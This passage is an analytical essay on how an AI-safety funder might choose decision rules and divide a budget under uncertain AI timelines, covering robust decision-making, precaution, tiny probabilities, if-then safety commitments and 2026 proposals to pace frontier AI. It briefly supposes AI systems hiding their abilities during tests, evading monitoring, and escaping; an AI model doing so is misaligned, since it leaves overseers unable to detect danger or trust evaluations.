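Robust decision-making is a method for finding a plan that does tolerably well under most sets of assumptions, even if another plan would do better under the most likely set. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the early 2000s for long-term policy, and water agencies have used it to plan for climate change. Planners test a possible plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

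A small version for the funder might test three plans against the fast and slow forecasts, then halve the assumed effectiveness of the plan each forecast favours. The figures are in basis points.

| Plan | Fast forecaster right | Fast, research half as effective | Slow forecaster right | Slow, culture half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 2.53 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All culture | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 0.96 |
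| 40% research, 60% culture | 1.49 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

If the funder can tolerate 1 basis point, only the mixed plan stays within that limit under both forecasts, provided the leverage figures are right. It clearly exceeds the limit if the slow forecast is right and culture achieves half as much as expected. The next version of the plan should therefore protect against that case, for example by funding the upkeep of safety habits or checking after three years whether they have lasted.

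Which plans pass depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.75 basis points, spending everything on culture also passes all four tests. The result also depends on the choice of models, since a thousand models that share the same mistake will make a bad plan look robust.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle is a popular answer to unknown risks. Strong versions require regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that such a principle forbids everything, because regulation and inaction also create risks. It can't help a government decide whether to release a powerful AI system, since releasing it might cause a catastrophe and withholding it might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured.

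In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay action without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later.

When probabilities are missing, maximin can be a sensible form of precaution. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles, one that gives you either $100 or a bullet and another that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second. Gardiner builds on John Rawls, who thought maximin suited cases where probabilities are missing or very uncertain, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains they give up. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

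Critics say that maximin is trivial under these conditions, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe for almost nothing, and absurd when precautions are expensive. Sunstein accepts much of this. He imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which is foolish if society can easily afford to lose $10 million. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in some cases of this kind.

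Stopping AI permanently would not meet Rawls's conditions, because most people care a lot about better medicine and higher incomes. Protected incident reporting comes much closer to meeting them, since it costs little and prevents almost nothing useful. A pause of a few months falls in between, and how much would be lost depends on whether rivals also pause.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value has its own problem when probabilities are extremely small. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor choosing where to give $2,000. One charity would certainly save a life with malaria nets. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a kind of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the positronium research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.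 Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the general view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any guaranteed smaller one.

Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at a very slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

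Anyone who rejects this outcome has to refuse one of the trades, and so accept that no prize, however large, could justify a minute extra risk. Otherwise, they must give up transitivity, the principle that an option better than a second one is also better than anything the second one beats. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to accept that what they should do today depends on events in ancient Egypt, which they can't affect.

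These drawbacks are serious, but they don't show that expected value works at every scale. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theory with classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails at extremely high speeds. Tarsney (2026) takes an intermediate position in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, arguing that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, but that in practice they must very often rank options by expected value.

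The funder is still dealing with probabilities of an ordinary size. Research lowers existential risk by 1.36 basis points, or about 1 in 7,400, which is roughly an American's chance of dying in a car accident in a given year, and people wear seat belts because of risks that size. Fanaticism starts to matter when the effect of $1 billion falls below about 1 in 42,000, because research then saves fewer of the people alive at the time than malaria nets would, and the case for it depends on future generations. With 100 trillion future lives, research would still match malaria nets if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 500 million. With 10²⁴ future lives, about 1 in 5 billion billion would be enough. No evidence could show whether a grant lowers the risk by such a small amount or raises it by the same amount.

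Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold would cause different problems. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, or one basis point. The research option would pass as a single programme, but if the funder divided it into ten equal grants, each would fail. Every small donor to a large cause would also have a reason to give nothing.

### When even the direction is unknown

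Hilary Greaves discusses a different difficulty in *Cluelessness* (2016), where we have specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms from an act but no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, also changes the size of future populations, and people disagree about whether that is good. Greaves worries less about cases like helping someone across the road. Helping delays a few drivers, which may change when couples meet and which children they have, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But there is no reason to think that helping makes a tyrant more likely than walking past does, so these effects cancel out in expectation.

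AI policy has many cases like this. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the point that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. Suppose a research programme removes 3 basis points of risk if companies use it to make their models safer, but adds 1 if it mainly helps them race. If q is the probability that it helps them race, its expected effect is

3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q.

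If the funder can say only that q is between 10% and 80%, the result ranges from a reduction of 2.6 basis points to an increase of 0.2. The funder then can't use expected value to decide whether the programme is worth having, but only because the range includes values above 75%. A small study of how companies used earlier safety research might rule those values out, and would be a better first purchase than the programme.

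Switching the focus to present harms wouldn't solve the problem. Rules against discrimination could strengthen the regulators who later have to control dangerous AI, or they could use up the political support those regulators will need. Greaves's argument is a reason to investigate the largest side effects and to prefer grants that the funder can stop, but not to favour whichever option has been studied least.

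### Taking risks on behalf of other people

The funder may be willing to gamble with its own money, but most of the people its choices affect have never been asked about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as cautiously as is reasonable. We know nothing about the attitudes of future people, so she thinks decisions that mainly affect them should give much more weight to the worst outcomes.

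Her theory starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious person might use the square of the probability. For the research option, this gives

0.3 + 0.65² × 0.7 + 0.3² × 2 = 0.78,

compared with 1.24 for culture and 1.42 for the mixture with 36% in research. A cautious funder would therefore divide the money.

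Applied to the whole future, the same caution can have a disturbing result. Suppose that human survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. With squared probabilities, it is

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

so extinction comes out slightly better. Richard Pettigrew used a more careful version of this argument to show where utilitarianism might lead once it includes caution on other people's behalf. The result depends on believing that survival could turn out much worse than extinction. If extinction were the worst possible outcome, the same caution would make preventing it more important.

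Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, denies that respect for other people supports this argument. He imagines two people who each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would raise one to 11 and reduce the other to 0. If both are cautious in the way described, each values the flip at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so someone who applies the cautious rule to the total sees no risk and flips the coin. Pettigrew also applies caution to the total, which may be defensible for other reasons but doesn't respect what either person wants.

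Applying the rule to each person separately would respect their wishes, but this doesn't work for future people. Many of them will exist only if events go a certain way, and Mogensen thinks a person who never exists has no level of welfare to include in the calculation. Under one proposed fix, a gamble counts as worse merely because it might add another person with a life worth living.

A government or an AI company can ask living people what risks they would accept, and respecting their answers may require more caution than maximizing expected value does. Mogensen's argument shows only that respect is a poor reason to extend the same caution to everyone who might ever live.

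### When each rule is defensible

| Rule | Defensible when | Weak when |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | the probabilities have some evidence behind them, and reasonable changes to them don't reverse the choice | the result depends on a minute chance of enormous value |
| Maximin | the odds are unknown, the worst case is intolerable and avoiding it costs little | the precaution gives up large benefits or creates another danger |
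| Minimax regret | people have agreed on the scenarios and options, and a very large missed opportunity would be hard to accept | someone can change the answer by adding an option |
| Ranges of probability | evidence rules out some values but doesn't support a single one | the range is so wide that it allows any choice |
| Robust decision-making | the plan can change and the models differ in important ways | all the models share a mistake |

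The same person can reasonably use different rules for different decisions. A charity choosing between research and culture can rely mainly on expected value, because both options are meant to reduce the danger and a mistake would waste part of its budget. An AI company deciding whether to launch a system that might kill everyone should give the worst case far more weight, because the people in danger haven't agreed to the risk and nobody could correct the mistake.

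A funder can easily choose a rule to suit an option it already prefers. For example, it could cite minimax regret to support research or maximin to support culture. The funder should therefore choose its rule, scenarios and options before it calculates the results. If it then wants to change the rule, it should be able to explain why without mentioning which option would win.

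## Dividing the budget and setting conditions for changing it

Suppose the funder chose expected value as its rule before doing any calculations, and set aside 30% of the budget for present harms on moral grounds. It has $700 million left to divide between research and culture. Culture scores 1.55 basis points and research 1.36, so culture should get all of the remaining money if returns are proportional to spending. But returns would diminish within each field, because the first grants would go to the best organisations and later grants to weaker ones.

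### Why diminishing returns favour a mixture

In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, so the next dollar is worth less when people have already spent more. If the funder spends r on research and c on culture, and nobody else spends anything, the next dollar is worth

1.355 ÷ r for research and 1.55 ÷ c for culture.

(The 1.355 is research's 1.36 before rounding.) As long as one of these is larger, the funder can do more good by moving a dollar to that option. The best split makes them equal, which gives research 47% and culture 53% of the $700 million left after present harms. The full $1 billion is then $300 million for present harms, $326 million for research and $374 million for culture.

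The table shows how this split changes with the probabilities. The present-harms option gets $300 million in every row.

| Probabilities used (early/middle/late) | Research | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Funder (30/35/35) | $326 million | $374 million |
| Early scenario raised (50/25/25) | $415 million | $285 million |
| Equal mixture (42.5/12.5/45) | $371 million | $329 million |
| Fast forecaster (80/10/10) | $532 million | $168 million |
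| Slow forecaster (5/15/80) | $153 million | $547 million |

Raising the early scenario's probability from 30% to 50% would move the whole $700 million from culture to research if returns were proportional, but only $89 million if they were logarithmic. Logarithmic returns also reduce the loss from using the wrong probability. If the right figure is 50% and the funder keeps its original split, the loss is equivalent to choosing the best split and wasting $22 million. The 47% for research also lies between the 36% under maximin and the 60% under minimax regret, so a funder who maximises expected value gets some of the protection that more cautious rules offer.

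The logarithmic model is unrealistic for very small amounts, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable and so gives every option some money. A programme may need $20 million before it can hire a competent team. If an option's share falls below such a minimum, the funder should leave it out.

### Filling gaps instead of copying the mixture

The right split depends on the total that everyone spends on each kind of work. Suppose others will spend $1.5 billion on research and $300 million on culture. The next dollar for culture is then worth almost six times as much as the next dollar for research, so a donor with $1 million who copied the 47/53 split would waste much of the $470,000 that went to research. Even the large funder should put its whole $700 million into culture, because after the last grant a dollar for culture would still be worth more than one for research. The split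 of $326 million and $374 million is right only if others spend little or already divide their money in about the same ratio.

Ord makes a similar point in his essay for Forethought, where he treats each person's work as a contribution to humanity's portfolio. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. But he thinks the people who already work on the problem full-time focus heavily on early dates, perhaps too heavily. He isn't sure, because the whole portfolio is hard to see. If they do focus too heavily on early dates, a new funder should lean towards work whose benefits would come later.

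Gap-filling can also go wrong when many people do it at once. If 20 donors with $50 million each notice the same $300 million gap, they may put $1 billion into it. They can avoid this by telling one another what they plan to fund. A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a shared table with specific kinds of work as rows, time periods as columns, and a rough leverage rating in each cell. Adding current spending to the table would show where the gaps are.

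Real budgets show little about how anyone made this choice. Coefficient Giving's 2026 plans include more than $1 billion for AI safety and $1 billion for GiveWell's charities, a nearly even split between existential risk and present needs, though AI didn't cause most of those needs. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security. These figures don't separate work on dangers that might come early from work on those that might come late.

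### A company, a government and a student

Delaney argues that people with the same timelines should still specialise in different scenarios, because their positions give them different leverage. Staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts should focus on very early dates, and secondary-school students on later ones.

An AI company has the most influence over the models it is building now. By 2045 it may have been overtaken or gone bankrupt, so most of its safety effort should go to the early scenario. The company also creates the danger, which gives it a duty the funder doesn't have. It can't justify neglecting the security of its own models by pointing out that other companies already spend a lot on security.

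A government has to prepare for every scenario, because nobody else can pass laws or send inspectors. In the distribution Ord takes from Kokotajlo, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. An administration that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Delaney thinks US policy work matters on almost all timelines, while policy work in middle powers matters more on medium and long ones. A smaller country might therefore put more effort into training inspectors and less into trying to influence next year's models.

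Governments often rank the threats they prepare for by likelihood and impact, which is difficult when nobody knows the likelihood. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes that no existing resource maps a wide range of AI scenarios to the response each would require. With such a map, a ministry could see that an escaped model and a large AI-assisted cyberattack both require a team that can shut down data centres at night, and set up that team without deciding which event is more likely.

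A student can't divide a career as a funder divides money. A 17-year-old who will start work in 2032 can do little about a danger that arises before then, but the funder's probabilities give a 63% chance that it won't have arisen by that time, so she should choose training that will still be useful in the 2030s and 2040s. A 24-year-old who can already test AI models for deception has a much better reason to start now. Delaney adds that it is easier to switch from short-term work to long-term work than the other way round, because a late danger leaves time to change plans. Building a community is an exception, since it takes years and nobody can rush it.

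### Triggers instead of dates

A funder, company or government can also decide now what it will do if a particular event occurs. Bengio and colleagues describe the if-then commitments that AI companies use. For example, a developer might promise that if its model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, it will strengthen security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* explains that these commitments are appealing because they settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when.

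Triggers don't remove the need for prediction entirely. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, takes three more to analyse the results, and would need a year to protect its models from a foreign intelligence service. The trigger has to go off at least 18 months before the danger, so someone has to predict which of today's abilities will lead to a dangerous one in 18 months. If progress doubles in speed, the same trigger gives only nine months' warning.

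Vague triggers are a common failure. One threshold in Anthropic's old policy was AI that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. A higher threshold for AI research was fairly precise, but the policy didn't explain how to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the company 25% on putting numbers on its thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. METR later disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed a warning threshold. Vague thresholds cause disputes like this just when the company has most to lose by agreeing that a threshold has been crossed.

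Vagueness also makes companies hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a company with weak triggers can claim to be about as careful as its competitors, who then face pressure to weaken theirs.

Companies can also rewrite a trigger before its conditions are met. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy set capability levels, the safeguards required at each, and a commitment to pause. The company dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. By 8 July, the latest version was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Frequent revision can improve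 a policy, but it also means that outsiders can't rely on today's wording still being in force when it matters.

The executive's argument has some merit. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave a numerical version, in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. With those odds, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. But every company can believe it is the one with the 80% chance.

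The third failure is detecting the danger too late. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's research speed, and at twice the usual pace, about five months of ordinary progress would happen in that time. The result also surprised specialists. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Futures Project's model had made such a large speed-up look very unlikely. Anyone who used that model to decide how often to check would probably have checked too rarely. An AI system that hides its abilities during tests could delay detection further.

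A better commitment names the test, the person who decides, and the deadline for acting. It also makes weakening the rule slow and public, for instance by requiring 90 days' notice. But a company can abandon those conditions too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that governments should be able to verify and enforce companies' commitments, because commercial pressure otherwise tends to override them.

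Governments have already restricted AI models because of their capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found it had similar capabilities. These restrictions show that a state can delay a release without knowing when an existential danger will arise, but not that it would stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

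### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. They argued that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

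In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

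On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry. If every company obeyed it, none could use the excuse that competitors are racing ahead.

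Anthropic has started with two smaller steps of its own: a six-week delay in pretraining its next model, and an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each model that "advances the frontier" to research capability improvements (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The AI Futures Project expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the six weeks. A waiting period would cause a longer delay because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates how much it would delay a superhuman AI researcher and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting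 period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much it would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. If the figures are roughly right, these waits fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

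Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he favours pausing AI research and development soon and trying to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build safe superintelligence, and modelling waiting periods cannot resolve that disagreement.

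The training delay may be more useful for the security and alignment work it allows than for the added time itself. Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether outsiders could tell a real delay from a normal gap between training runs. One suggested that Anthropic might just be using the time and computing power to refine models it had already pretrained. The evaluators inside the company could check this, and whether security has improved by the time training starts in January.

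These measures hardly change the funder's budget. Suppose 20 of the early scenario's 30 percentage points fall in 2029, spread evenly through the year. Delaying the danger by three days would then move less than 0.2 points into the middle scenario. A five-month delay, the longest in Lifland's range, would lower the early scenario's probability to about 22% and move about $37 million from research to culture. The funder shouldn't make that change yet, because Congress hasn't passed the waiting period. VandeHei and Allen point out that no new laws followed in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

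### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones can't. For example, a $20 million yearly compliance bill is 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 40% for one that brings in $50 million.

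A law could exempt small developers, but safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. Sacks's objection is strongest against audits of every model and much weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly restrain the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks has suggested the companies slow down voluntarily and be held accountable through product liability instead of an approval system. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. He says that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that only wanted lighter rules would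 be unlikely to ask for this. Liability alone is too weak here because no company could pay for an existential catastrophe.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asking for too little government control. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but also that all of Amodei's September proposals benefited Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Bank supervisors have power because the state requires banks to admit them. Evaluators at Anthropic work there with the company's permission, earn a fifth as much as its staff, and may eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei's November plan would make such evaluators compulsory. That answers part of the objection, but it would still matter who paid the evaluators and whether they could later join the company.

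Someone who benefits from a rule may still be right that it is needed. A legislator can ask whether a rule would reduce the danger, whether it restrains the company that proposed it, and whether that company could rewrite it later. Most of Amodei's proposals do well on the first two questions. The answer to the third depends on who drafts the details, so legislators should get their technical advice from people who neither work for AI companies nor hope to.

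### A review routine

Before it makes the first grant, the funder should write down how it will review its decision. Otherwise, it will be tempted to treat welcome evidence as decisive and dismiss the rest. The intervals and actions in this table are suggestions.

| What to check | How often | Example of a stated action |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress, measured by outsiders | every three months | if the early scenario reaches 50%, aim for $415 million for research |
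| Serious incidents, especially concealment | within two weeks of each | hold an extra review if models at two companies have evaded monitoring |
| What others are funding | every year | stop paying for work that someone else has taken over |
| Whether research changed what companies do | every year | end a line of work if no developer has used it after two years |
| Whether safety habits have lasted | every three years | pay for upkeep or close the programme |
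| Credence in each moral view | every three years | settle it before calculating which option gains |

Three months is a sensible interval for checking the speed of progress, because the AI Futures Project changed its forecast drastically in less time than that. But the funder shouldn't move money every time a forecast changes. Raising the early scenario's probability by five percentage points shifts only about $23 million, and the disruption to staff and projects may outweigh the benefit. The funder could decide to move money only when the target changes by at least $50 million.

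The funder also has to keep some money uncommitted, because it can't move money it has already promised, even if a condition for changing the budget is met. Short grants make this easier, but good people may not join a five-year training programme that has funding for only two years. One compromise is to guarantee five years of funding for training and two for research on current models, and to keep a reserve for responding to new evidence.

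The leverage figures need updating along with the probabilities. Research that starts in January 2029 and takes two years can't help with a danger that arises that December. By then, the early scenario is a reason to fund emergency preparations that could be ready within months.

When a year passes without the danger arising, the funder should update its probabilities by an amount it can calculate. It places 10 of the early scenario's 30 percentage points in 2027 and 2028, so it expects a 90% chance that both years pass without the danger arising. If they do, the early scenario falls from 30% to 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%, and the other two rise to about 39% each. The funder can publish this modest update in advance.

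The public may react more strongly. Ord warns that people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. If the danger comes in the 2040s, people who warned too confidently may have lost their influence when it is most needed. Ord therefore advises against making claims that will look discredited if AI takes longer.

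That is no reason to hide a serious early risk. A funder can say that the danger has a one-in-ten chance of arising by the end of 2028, and add that it probably won't have arisen by then. The funder can also publish forecasts that people can check sooner, such as which tasks AI will be able to do next year. Its case for a new measure is stronger if it mentions benefits that don't depend on when the danger arises. For example, incident reporting would help people harmed by bad medical advice even if no existential danger arose for decades.

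If a forecaster gave a high probability to something that didn't happen, the funder should say so. Suppose the funder starts by giving equal weight to its fast and slow forecasters, and the danger hasn't arisen by January 2030. The fast forecaster gave that outcome a 20% chance and the slow one 95%, so the fast forecaster's weight falls from 50% to about 17%. The funder should publish the new weights next to the old ones, along with any grants it has changed as a result.
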